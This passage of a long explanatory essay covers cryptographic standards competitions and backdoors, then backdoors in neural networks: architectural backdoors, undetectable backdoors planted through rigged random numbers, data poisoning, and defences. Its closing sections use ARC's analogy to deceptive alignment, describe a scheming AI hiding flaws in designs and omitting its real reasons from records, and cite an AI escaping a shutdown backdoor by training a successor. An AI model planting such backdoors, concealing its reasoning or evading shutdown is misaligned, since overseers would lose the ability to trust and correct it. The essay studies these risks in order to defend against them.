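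Twenty-one teams submitted packages, and NIST accepted the 15 complete ones in August 1998. That month Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, MAGENTA, at the first AES conference, and six cryptographers who were there quickly wrote up an attack on it. Four of the six had helped design rival entries. Anyone who broke a competitor's cipher got a publication and, if they had their own entry, better odds of winning, though NIST offered no prize money.

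In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Cryptographers kept attacking the finalists. The Twofish team, for instance, published an attack on seven of Rijndael's ten rounds, which did not threaten the full cipher but helped NIST judge its security margin. Serpent had a much larger margin, since the best attack reached only nine of its 32 rounds, but it was slower in software. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and explained the choice in a report of more than a hundred pages. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough and thought Rijndael had the best combination of security and speed across different devices.

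The choice has held up well. In 2011 researchers found an attack on the full cipher that, for 128-bit keys, is about four times faster than trying every key, but it still takes around $2^{126}$ steps.

A competition makes it harder for a hostile designer to get a weakened design adopted, because the designer no longer sets the criteria and has to beat rival entries (14 in the AES competition) while the rival teams look for flaws. It doesn't help against an attack that only the designer knows. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 15 years, and during that time an agency that knew of it could have entered a cipher vulnerable to it and passed public review.

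Changes made after a competition also escape its review. From 2007 to 2012 NIST ran a similar competition for a hash function, SHA-3, accepting 51 of 64 entries and choosing Keccak from five finalists. In August 2013 it proposed new parameters to make Keccak faster. For the longest version, these would have cut the security against finding a message with a given hash from 512 bits to 256. Keccak's designers supported the change, and 256 bits is still far beyond any attacker's reach. But the Snowden reports appeared a few weeks later, critics objected that reviewers had spent years on a different version, and NIST went back to the original parameters. The change was probably harmless, but the objection was sound because a late edit to Dual EC had repaired its backdoor.

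### Rainbow and SIKE

In 1994 Peter Shor described how a large quantum computer could recover $k$ from $kP$ and break RSA, the other widely used public-key system. Nobody has built such a machine, but in 2016 NIST asked for public-key schemes that would resist one. This time it also required submitters to explain where any constants or tables came from, to help rule out backdoors.

NIST received 82 submissions for its post-quantum standards and accepted 69. Reviewers broke several of these within weeks. NIST kept 26 for the second round in 2019, named seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020, and picked four schemes to standardise in July 2022. In 2024 it published standards for the main two, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

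Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the seven finalists. A Rainbow signature is a solution to a large system of quadratic equations. Anyone can check a solution, but finding one is hard without knowing the structure the signer hid in the equations. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which recovered a secret key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours. Beullens had co-designed a competing scheme, LUOV, which a team that included one of Rainbow's inventors had broken two years earlier.

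SIKE failed even later. It used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that respect the addition of points. Each user takes a secret path of isogenies from a public starting curve and publishes the curve where the path ends. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a path from its two ends alone. But to agree on a key, each user must also publish where their secret isogenies send certain points. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that these extra points reveal the path.

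*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes an attack that guesses the secret path one step at a time. For each guess, the attack uses the extra points to glue two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object, which later splits back into two curves if the guess is right but almost never does if it is wrong. In the smallest version of SIKE, one user's secret is a path of 137 steps with three options at each. Trying whole paths would take up to $3^{137} \approx 2^{217}$ attempts, whereas testing each step separately takes a few hundred. The program first took about an hour on one processor core, and a later version took ten minutes.

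Researchers had studied the underlying scheme for 11 years, and NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round less than a month before the 2022 attack. Christophe Petit's 2017 attack on unusual variants of the scheme, which used the extra points, had been a warning. The theorem behind the 2022 attack dates from 1997, but it came from a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said afterwards that he and other cryptographers don't understand much of the relevant published mathematics.

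Daniel Bernstein measured the overall failure rate in *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023). By then, 33 of the 69 accepted submissions had turned out to be weaker than required, at least in their smallest version. Reviewers caught 21 of these in the first round, which lasted about a year, and 12 of the remaining 48 failed later. The schemes NIST selected for the second round did no better, as 10 of 28 failed. That may be partly because researchers concentrated on the schemes still in the running.

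A scheme that survived a year of expert attack therefore still had at least a one-in-four chance of having a flaw. These schemes were much newer than the ideas behind AES, so the figure doesn't carry over to other fields, but it is one of the few measurements of what open review misses. The process did catch Rainbow and SIKE before either became a standard, though Rainbow might have become one if NIST had finished two years earlier.

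### Whether to keep the old scheme

Hybrid deployment protects users against a late discovery of this kind. Two computers run both an old and a new key exchange and hash the results together:

$$K = H(k_{\text{old}} \,\|\, k_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings. An attacker who recovers only one of the two inputs still cannot compute $K$. If each scheme has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

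In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, paired with X25519, a key exchange on Curve25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, X25519 still protected any traffic recorded during the test.

Government agencies disagree about how long to keep the older algorithm in hybrids. The NSA says it is confident enough in the new algorithms not to require hybrids in classified systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats hybrids as a temporary measure, while the German and French agencies recommend them. The dispute reached TLS in 2025, when the group that maintains the protocol took up a proposal for connections that use ML-KEM alone, and Bernstein filed formal complaints.

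People who want to drop the old scheme argue that a hybrid is more complicated, so programmers will make more mistakes, and that everyone will have to migrate a second time to remove the old half. They add that the old half will provide no security once quantum computers arrive. Their opponents answer that it adds little overhead. X25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction to ML-KEM messages of more than a thousand bytes, and browsers already contain the code. It also protects users from both bugs in new ML-KEM software and new mathematical attacks on ML-KEM.

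The case for hybrids looks stronger for key exchange than for signatures, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it if someone later breaks ML-KEM. A forger needs a working attack while people still accept the key, so users who replace a broken signature scheme in time lose little.

New results in late 2026 made both halves look less secure. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-found results on lattices, the regular grids of points whose geometry underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of outside cryptographers had seen them two weeks earlier and gave its verdict the same day, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, which consist of $k$ blocks of size $n$. For a fixed $k$, its running time grows roughly as

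$$n^{O(\log n)} = 2^{O((\log n)^2)}.$$

Cryptographers had believed the computation required was exponential in $n$, so doubling $n$ would double the exponent. Under the new attack, going from $n = 256$ to $n = 512$ raises the exponent by only about a quarter.

The attack is useless at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions, and attacks needing far fewer operations were already known to be impractical. The attack gains most when $n$ grows, but the standards keep $n$ at 256 and increase $k$ for more security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concluded that the work does not break lattice-based cryptography.

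The reviewers expect the attack to improve soon, though they don't know whether any improvement will affect real systems. They advised users to continue the move to post-quantum schemes, to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, and to use hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. If Valsorda's reading of the NSA notice is right, the Curve25519 half of the most common web hybrid may be weaker than people thought. A hybrid doesn't need to include an elliptic curve, so users could instead pair a lattice scheme with one built on error-correcting codes, such as HQC, which NIST selected in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM.

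### Two secret ciphers

By contrast, the European standards institute ETSI kept the ciphers GEA-1 and TEA1 secret. GEA-1, from 1998, encrypted data on early mobile internet connections. TEA1 is part of TETRA, a radio system from the 1990s that police forces, emergency services and industrial sites use in many countries.

| Cipher | Nominal key | Effective strength | Public analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
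| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 2021 |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2023 |

Christof Beierle, Patrick Derbez and colleagues obtained GEA-1 from a source they did not name and analysed it in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). The cipher uses its key to fill three registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and combines their outputs with XOR. The shortest and longest registers hold 64 bits between them, but can start in only $2^{40}$ of their roughly $2^{64}$ possible joint states. An attacker can make a table of the middle register's output from each of its $2^{32}$ states, then check, for each of the $2^{40}$ joint states of the other two, whether the table contains an output that combines with theirs to match the cipher's known output. The attack needs 44.5 gibibytes of memory and 65 bits of known output.

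The researchers argued that the loss of 24 bits was deliberate. It comes from an unusual interaction between two of the registers and the key-loading procedure. They tried a million random choices of registers, and none came close to a loss that large. They also pointed to a motive, since export rules in the 1990s often limited ciphers to 40 bits and the design requirements for GEA-1 included exportability. An ETSI spokesperson then confirmed to the press that the designers had followed export rules that limited the algorithm's strength.

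The evidence of intent is stronger for GEA-1 than for the Russian S-box, whose structure nobody has found a way to exploit. GEA-1's unlikely structure makes the attack possible and reduces the cipher's strength to a level that regulators had asked for.

The security firm Midnight Blue extracted TEA1 from a Motorola radio and published its findings in 2023. The cipher compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes. ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" and again cited export rules. But buyers thought they were getting an 80-bit cipher, and anyone who knew about the compression could read their traffic, so the term is accurate whatever the motive was. ETSI later agreed to publish the TETRA algorithms.

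Neither flaw was especially subtle. Entrants in a competition would very probably have noticed that a cipher discarded 48 bits of its key, but for more than 20 years few people could examine it because it was secret.

### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices such as sensors. They are unusually simple. A round of Speck uses one addition, two rotations and two XORs, with no S-box. The designers had to choose how far to rotate, but on 64-bit words there are at most $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ pairs of rotations, far fewer than the number of ways to fill an S-box.

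From 2014 the US delegation asked ISO to add the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers to its standard for lightweight ciphers. The paper introducing them had not explained the design choices or included the NSA's security analysis, and delegates from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. In 2017 the NSA withdrew the smaller versions as a compromise, but ISO still rejected the ciphers in 2018. Tomer Ashur, a member of the Belgian delegation, said the Americans had refused to supply the usual level of technical detail.

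The NSA's designers had replied to some of this in a set of notes in 2017. They explained, for example, that an eight-bit processor can rotate by eight positions simply by moving whole bytes. They also pointed out that academics had published dozens of papers on the ciphers without breaking a full version. The agency told Reuters it firmly believed the ciphers were secure and had developed them to protect US government equipment. Critics found the notes late, and also incomplete because the NSA described its internal analysis without publishing enough of it for others to check.

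The NSA had a good case on the technical evidence alone. The best published attacks reach roughly three quarters of the rounds, which leaves a thin margin but doesn't break the ciphers, and simple ciphers leave little room to hide anything. However, the delegates also had to consider attacks that the NSA might know and they did not, and public papers couldn't show whether such attacks existed. The designers' own analysis could have helped by showing what they had tested for and where they had stopped.

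ISO also gave up little by refusing the ciphers. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on inexpensive phones, but after the controversy it designed a replacement, Adiantum, from components that the public had already studied. A standards body with no other usable design would have found it harder to refuse. The rejection wasn't complete, since another ISO committee included both ciphers in a standard for radio tags later in 2018.

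### How NIST kept its position

After the Snowden reports, NIST had to explain how Dual EC had passed its review. In 2014 it asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, to examine its methods. They found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. They advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently and reject it if necessary. They also advised it to keep better records of its decisions.

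NIST adopted rules in 2016 that commit it to seeking public comment on drafts, explaining how it dealt with the comments, and acknowledging the NSA's contributions. It continued to work with the NSA, which the law requires it to consult. The rules make it harder to keep an instruction like the one Johnson received about $Q$ out of the record, but they work only if NIST has enough experts to notice a bad explanation.

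Most of the world kept using NIST's standards even before the reforms were complete. *Dueling Over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) gives several reasons. NIST had dropped Dual EC quickly once the reports appeared. It had also cooperated with academic cryptographers for about 15 years and had a record of sound standards, which the paper credits largely to public vetting. Some governments and companies wanted to write their own standards, but no credible alternative to NIST appeared.

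The last point makes NIST's survival harder to interpret. If users had nowhere else to go, their staying is weak evidence that they trusted NIST. The competitions are better evidence, because cryptographers from many countries kept submitting designs and attacking each other's. European teams had designed both AES and SHA-3. Users of those algorithms need to trust NIST much less than users of Dual EC did, since NIST only ran the contests and the reviewers published their results.

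### When a stronger analyst arrives

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026 are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early.

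Government agencies have confirmed only the outline of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said a little more than the NSA and other US agencies had. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. He expected it to remain a concern for national security rather than ordinary crime. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so it did not discover the flaw independently.

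According to Soghoian, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards in its statement of 3 December and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones, but it named no algorithm and doesn't appear to have addressed the private disclosures. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the attacks break anything outright or only weaken it.

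Even this outline changes how much comfort anyone can take from a clean record. Suppose that one design in five has a serious flaw and that reviewers find nine flaws in ten. A design that survives review then has a flaw with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

But if the flaws are of a kind the reviewers can't find, a design's survival is no evidence that it is sound, and the probability stays at 20%. Many years of public study had shown that the affected systems were hard for people to break, but not how hard they would be for a better mathematician. A designer that good at mathematics could also put a flaw where human reviewers would be unlikely to find it.

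People can check an attack they could not have found, as Whitehouse's confirmation suggests. They can therefore use a stronger analyst they don't trust, because an AI that claims to have broken a cipher has to show the attack. A report that the AI found nothing is harder to use, since the AI may not have tried or may be concealing what it found. With AI safety proposals, even a claimed flaw can be hard to confirm. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. If several unrelated models tried hard to break a system and failed, that would be real evidence of its security.

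Outsiders may soon learn less about AI research on cryptography. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on 7 December that the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances for this research and let the agency see the findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed. Companies and independent experts objected that the controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

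The agency has a reason to want publication delayed, since a published attack would help criminals before users could upgrade. But the AES competition worked because anyone who broke an entry could tell everyone else. Under the proposed rules, the agency, whose job is to read other people's messages, would hear of a break first and might be able to decide how long users kept trusting the broken design.

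## Neural network architectures and training runs that can carry a backdoor

Engineers who build AI systems also rely on designs by people they don't know. A company that wants to read number plates on a private road might download a neural network from a public library, train it further on its own photographs, test it and put it to use. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, imagine that a driver who uses the road has tampered with the design so that the network misreads any plate with a certain sticker beside it. The sticker is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor.

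A network's architecture is the list of operations that turn an input into an output. Many of these operations use adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them step by step until the outputs fit the examples in the training data. Engineers usually publish an architecture as a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code, which other people can use to train a network on their own data.

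Until 2022, nearly all known backdoors in neural networks were in the weights. An attacker could put them there by adding doctored examples to the training data or by editing the weights directly. A user who distrusted a network could therefore retrain it from random weights on clean data. This was expensive but seemed safe, because it would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it.

### A backdoor that survives retraining

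In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that retraining an untrusted network from scratch does not always make it safe. They compared a backdoor planted through training data, one written into the weights by hand, and one built into the architecture. The trigger was a tiny checkerboard in the corner of an image. Acting as the attacker, they trained the networks on a standard set of small photographs and confirmed that all three backdoors worked. Then, acting as the defender, they discarded the weights and retrained each network from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities.

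The backdoors in the data and the weights disappeared, but the one in the architecture remained, and the checkerboard reduced the network's accuracy to random guessing. In the paper's example, the network labelled every face that had a checkerboard on it as Will Smith.

Retraining fails here because some operations in a network have no weights, so training can't change them. A backdoor built only from such operations is present whatever the weights are. It also needs a route from the input to the output that bypasses everything trainable, or training may cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore proposed rejecting any architecture with such a route. They also suggested looking for unusual components, either by eye or with software that calculates the range of values each component can produce. They were somewhat reassured that their attacker could cause mistakes but could not choose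 which ones.

Two years later, a team with several of the same members undercut much of that reassurance. Langford and colleagues described 12 types of architectural backdoor, half of which let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives. They also built one that responds to the network's own output, so a reviewer who checks only what happens to the raw image would miss it. When they trained backdoored and clean networks from the same random starting point, the weights were identical to the last bit, and no accuracy test on ordinary images could tell the networks apart.

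### What reviewers noticed

If accuracy tests can't reveal the backdoor, somebody has to inspect the design itself. Langford and colleagues studied such inspection with 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates. In the first part, participants didn't know the study was about backdoors. They read the code for two architectures, with a minute for each, and said which they preferred and why. In the second part, they were told what a backdoor might do and had two minutes per file to point out anything suspicious.

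Participants preferred the backdoored architecture in 12 of 36 comparisons. This result, which the paper calls surprising, reveals little about backdoors because each pair consisted of two different architectures. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 network with a clean MNASNet network chose MNASNet, and they might have done so even if MobileNetV2 had been clean. Most gave reasons such as familiarity, simplicity and coding style. Participants rarely mentioned the malicious code, and when they did, they soon dismissed it.

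In the second part, participants reviewed backdoored files 30 times and identified the backdoor 11 times, which is the 37% in the paper's abstract, although the count in the paper's text is ten. They found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of two of the architectures, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four. For one of those four, the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, and five of the six people who reviewed the file still missed the backdoor.

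Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean files. Their most common false alarm was a line that downloads pretrained weights from an external address, which is a reasonable concern even though the line was harmless here.

The 37% is very imprecise because it comes from only 30 reviews. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 54% if the reviews were independent, but they were not, because the same people reviewed several files. Two minutes is also far less than a serious audit would take. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal. The study shows that people with relevant training can miss a backdoor in a short file after a warning, but it can't show how often professional auditors would miss one. A later survey nevertheless described the participants as "professional reviewers".

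In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with a better comparison, between clean and backdoored versions of the same architecture. The 14 participants (11 students and three people from industry) had 15 minutes for four files. They preferred the backdoored version in 18 of 28 choices, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors.

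This study is also too small to give a reliable rate, and its backdoors were different. But the researchers had already picked out the relevant files, which a real auditor would have to find among many others.

Langford and colleagues also gave their six backdoored files to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless code, while the free version of ChatGPT found none. Both systems are long obsolete, so the test is weak evidence of how well AI could review code now.

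### Defences for suspect architectures

Reviewers can narrow down what they have to read, because an architectural backdoor must recognise its trigger whatever values the weights take. To do that, it must read data whose meaning the attacker can predict, such as the raw input, the final output, or the result of a component that stays fixed during training. Langford and colleagues advise reviewers to trace where such data goes and ignore the rest. They also suggest banning long chains of operations without weights, except for a few well-known ones.

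Their other proposal is for the user to add small trainable layers before and after the suspect network, so that a trigger is distorted before it reaches the network. The user doesn't have to find the backdoor or its trigger. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. They claim only that it partly disables such backdoors, and an attacker who expected the extra layers might choose a trigger that survives them.

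*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reviews the whole range of defences and concludes that practical ones for large models remain elusive. Software can compare a finished network with the intended design and flag any additions. This catches tampering by a compiler or an export tool, but misses a backdoor that was already in the intended design. Searching for inputs that make a network misbehave works poorly when the trigger combines several conditions. Formal verification can prove that no input very close to a given example sets off a backdoor, but it is too slow for large networks. Most public test collections contain backdoors in data or weights, so it is hard to measure how well any defence works against architectural ones.

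It is also unclear how common architectural backdoors are. A commercial scanner flagged about 352,000 issues of all kinds in 51,700 publicly shared models, and some of the flagged files contained structures that resemble architectural backdoors. According to Childress and colleagues, nobody has publicly shown that any of these structures can be triggered.

Another approach is to detect the backdoor when someone uses it. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on records of how clean inputs change as they pass through a network's layers. On one model, it flagged all 500 inputs that contained the trigger, along with 2.6% of clean inputs. On another, it flagged 92.4% of inputs with the trigger and about 10% of clean ones. The detector needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers tested it against their own backdoor, which wasn't designed to evade it.

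### Backdoors in the random numbers

An architecture is short enough to read, but a trained network can have billions of weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain simple networks can carry a backdoor that reading every weight would not reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model, but can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

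"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers a bank that has a company train its loan-approval model. The paper proves two kinds of result, which differ in what the bank can examine. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, and the company can plant a backdoor in any model. The trigger is a digital signature hidden in the application. Without the company's private key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. This holds as long as secure digital signatures exist.

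The stronger result covers a bank that sees everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces a model of the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers describing an application, and $g_i \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of them. The trainer draws the weights $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. The bank grants or denies the loan based on the sign of the total.

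A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, using the bank's own data, but draw the random numbers from a rigged source. The rigged numbers share a hidden pattern that depends on a secret list of numbers $k$. Adding $k$ to any application flips the sign of every cosine, so the total changes sign, which reverses the decision.

To tell rigged numbers from honestly generated ones, the bank would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Researchers have shown that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. (The attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 works on lattices with special structure.) Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

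Unlike the Dual EC backdoor, this one is easy to steal. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, and can then use it to alter any other application.

The theorem doesn't cover the networks behind modern AI systems. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper on hiding backdoors in larger networks, notes that the stronger result applies only to networks with a single layer and weights from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended undetectability to arbitrary networks, but only with a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. For the simple networks, however, Collins, who gives an NSA email address, built a working backdoor with Cumberland and Dunn, using two ordinary scientific programming libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

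### Randomness in curves and in training

The random numbers in a training run are like the unexplained seeds of the NIST curves, because in both cases users can't tell from the published values whether the author chose them honestly. But the author of a curve could only try seed after seed, while the trainer can choose the secret first and then generate random numbers that depend on it, as the designer of Dual EC could do with $d$.

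Transparent generation would therefore help more here than it did with the curves. If the trainer had to publish a seed and derive every $g_i$ from it with a hash, this backdoor would be infeasible, because the trainer could no longer build the numbers around a secret. The trainer could still search through seeds for one that produces some more common flaw, so it would be better for the bank to supply the seed.

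Goldwasser and colleagues similarly suggest that the client could provide the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, so that one honest server is enough. The client also needs proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, and producing that proof currently takes far more computation than the training itself.

All these remedies assume that the client already knows which algorithm to run and is buying only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues say the problem is considerably harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, and leave it for future work. A team that adopts a training method designed by an AI faces this harder problem. It can rule out this particular backdoor by running the training on its own computers with its own random numbers, but it still has to decide whether the method is sound.

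### Doubts about the theorem

Some details of the 2022 paper are in dispute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in late 2025, that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out technical issues with it and that more work was needed to clarify the situation. He didn't say what the issues were.

Gunn and Christ pointed out that, in the lattice-based construction from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one can find more powerful misleading inputs than the backdoor provides. If outsiders can do this without the secret key, the key gives its holder less of an advantage than the theorem suggests. The model would still be unsafe, because more people could fool it.

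Aaronson also stresses that a backdoor may be removable even if it is undetectable. His example is a secret phrase that well-meaning developers plant in an AI so that they can shut it down if it is dangerous. Even if the AI couldn't find the phrase in its own weights, it might escape the backdoor, for example by training a successor that lacks it. Likewise, a defender may be able to remove a hostile backdoor without detecting it.

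### Removal without detection

The easiest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the network a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can fail completely. Any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under further training of the usual kind, so a backdoor in it would survive.

They had more success with a method called smoothing. Instead of asking the model about an application $x$, the bank asks about many slightly altered copies and averages the answers:

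$$\tilde h(x) = \text{average of } h(x + z) \text{ over random noise } z.$$

Two applications that differ by much less than the noise now get almost the same answer, so a small change can no longer reverse the decision. This works even if the model is malicious. However, the answers stay accurate only if the correct decisions also vary smoothly, and accuracy falls as the bank adds more noise.

The bank also has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. An attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, just as a saboteur who knew the salt in advance could design a random number generator whose backdoor still works with that salt.

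In 2025 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved a more general result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They showed that for some tasks a user can remove backdoors from a model without finding them, and without seeing its code or weights. The idea is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that each input is a string of bits, and the correct answer $f(x)$ is the XOR of some fixed but unknown selection of them. Then for any string $r$,

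$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r).$$

To find $f(x)$, the user picks $r$ at random, queries the model on $x \oplus r$ and $r$, and XORs the two answers. Each query on its own is a random string, so even an attacker who chose $x$ can't steer the model towards a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of all strings, this method gives the right answer at least 98% of the time. Repeating it with fresh random strings and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely.

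The theorem also covers richer tasks, including some where the correct answers are close to a polynomial. But its guarantee holds only if the correct answers have this kind of structure and the user knows that they do. Nobody has found such a structure for recognising faces, let alone for judging whether a safety argument is sound. For tasks like these, the theorem gives no reason to think that a backdoor can be removed.

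### Backdoors planted through data

An attacker who can influence only the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor by labelling examples so that the model learns to misbehave on only some inputs. It examines whether such a backdoor can follow a rule that the attacker knows but no defender could work out.

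Kaneko proves that an attacker can't use labelled examples to teach a model a trigger rule that a defender couldn't also learn from such examples. If the attacker's training procedure teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run that procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

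Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on a secret that was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when recovering the secret was a hard cryptographic problem.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the secret enters through the random numbers, because Kaneko excludes that route. He also excludes directly edited weights and training inputs constructed around a secret. These routes can be dangerous in practice. Childress and colleagues describe a backdoor that researchers built into a language model as an encrypted circuit. The best available methods for provoking hidden behaviour couldn't reliably activate it.

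The proof also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. If the attacker has never used the backdoor, the defender may have none. Even then, the result is a reason for a team that gets its training examples from an AI to choose its own architecture, random numbers and training code.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

So far the attacker has been a person with access to someone else's network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, applies the same ideas to an AI that might itself be the threat. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines deceptive alignment as the possibility that an AI behaves well in training because it has worked out what its trainers want, then behaves differently once it sees signs that training is over. Such an AI resembles a backdoored network, with those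 signs as the trigger. The main difference is that its backdoor arose in ordinary training instead of being planted by someone.

ARC's results concern a defender who checks each input as it arrives, as Briglia and colleagues' detector does. In ARC's game, an attacker first commits to a clean function. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function that behaves differently from the clean one on the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

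A defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ measures how flexible the class of functions is. For a neural network, $d$ is similar to the number of weights. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect one on random inputs, and reports a backdoor when most of their outputs differ from the suspect model's. Because each new model is trained on few examples, it is unlikely to learn behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

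Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no computationally efficient defender can catch. ARC doesn't expect training to produce anything so precisely engineered, but notes that most trained networks are already very hard to interpret.

ARC doubts that the imitation strategy would work against deceptive alignment. The strategy depends on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive AI would respond to signs it had identified by reasoning. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. ARC is more hopeful about records of the training process, because they might play a role similar to that of the attacker's secret, which lets a defender easily spot the backdoor.

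Unlike the AI in ARC's analogy, an AI that proposes a design is the possible attacker, and the backdoor would be in something it gives to other people. If the AI is scheming, the theory of backdoors fits this case better than ARC's, because there is a real adversary who may choose the trigger and know how reviewers work. The lesson about order also applies, so a team should draw its own random numbers only after the AI has committed to a design.

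Training records are less helpful when an AI designed the training method. They show what the method did, but any secret would be in the AI's reasons for choosing it. The team could also record the AI's design work, though a scheming AI might leave its real reasons out of those records.

Rigidity is also hard to achieve for architectures. Langford and colleagues observe that engineers mostly choose an architecture because it performs well, and can rarely justify every part of it. Automated architecture search already produces irregular designs that are hard to inspect. Childress and colleagues describe research in which tampering with the goal of such a search led it to select designs with an exploitable shortcut. If an AI submits an odd-looking architecture that outperforms the alternatives, reviewers may have no simpler version to compare it with.

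Backdoor theory also doesn't cover many of the ways a design proposed by an AI could be bad. It defines a backdoored network as one that behaves normally on almost all inputs and misbehaves on rare ones. A training method that made models slightly too eager to please would affect ordinary conversations and need no trigger. Ordinary tests are more likely to catch such a flaw, if someone thinks to measure it.

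## AI-written proofs and circuits that a machine can check

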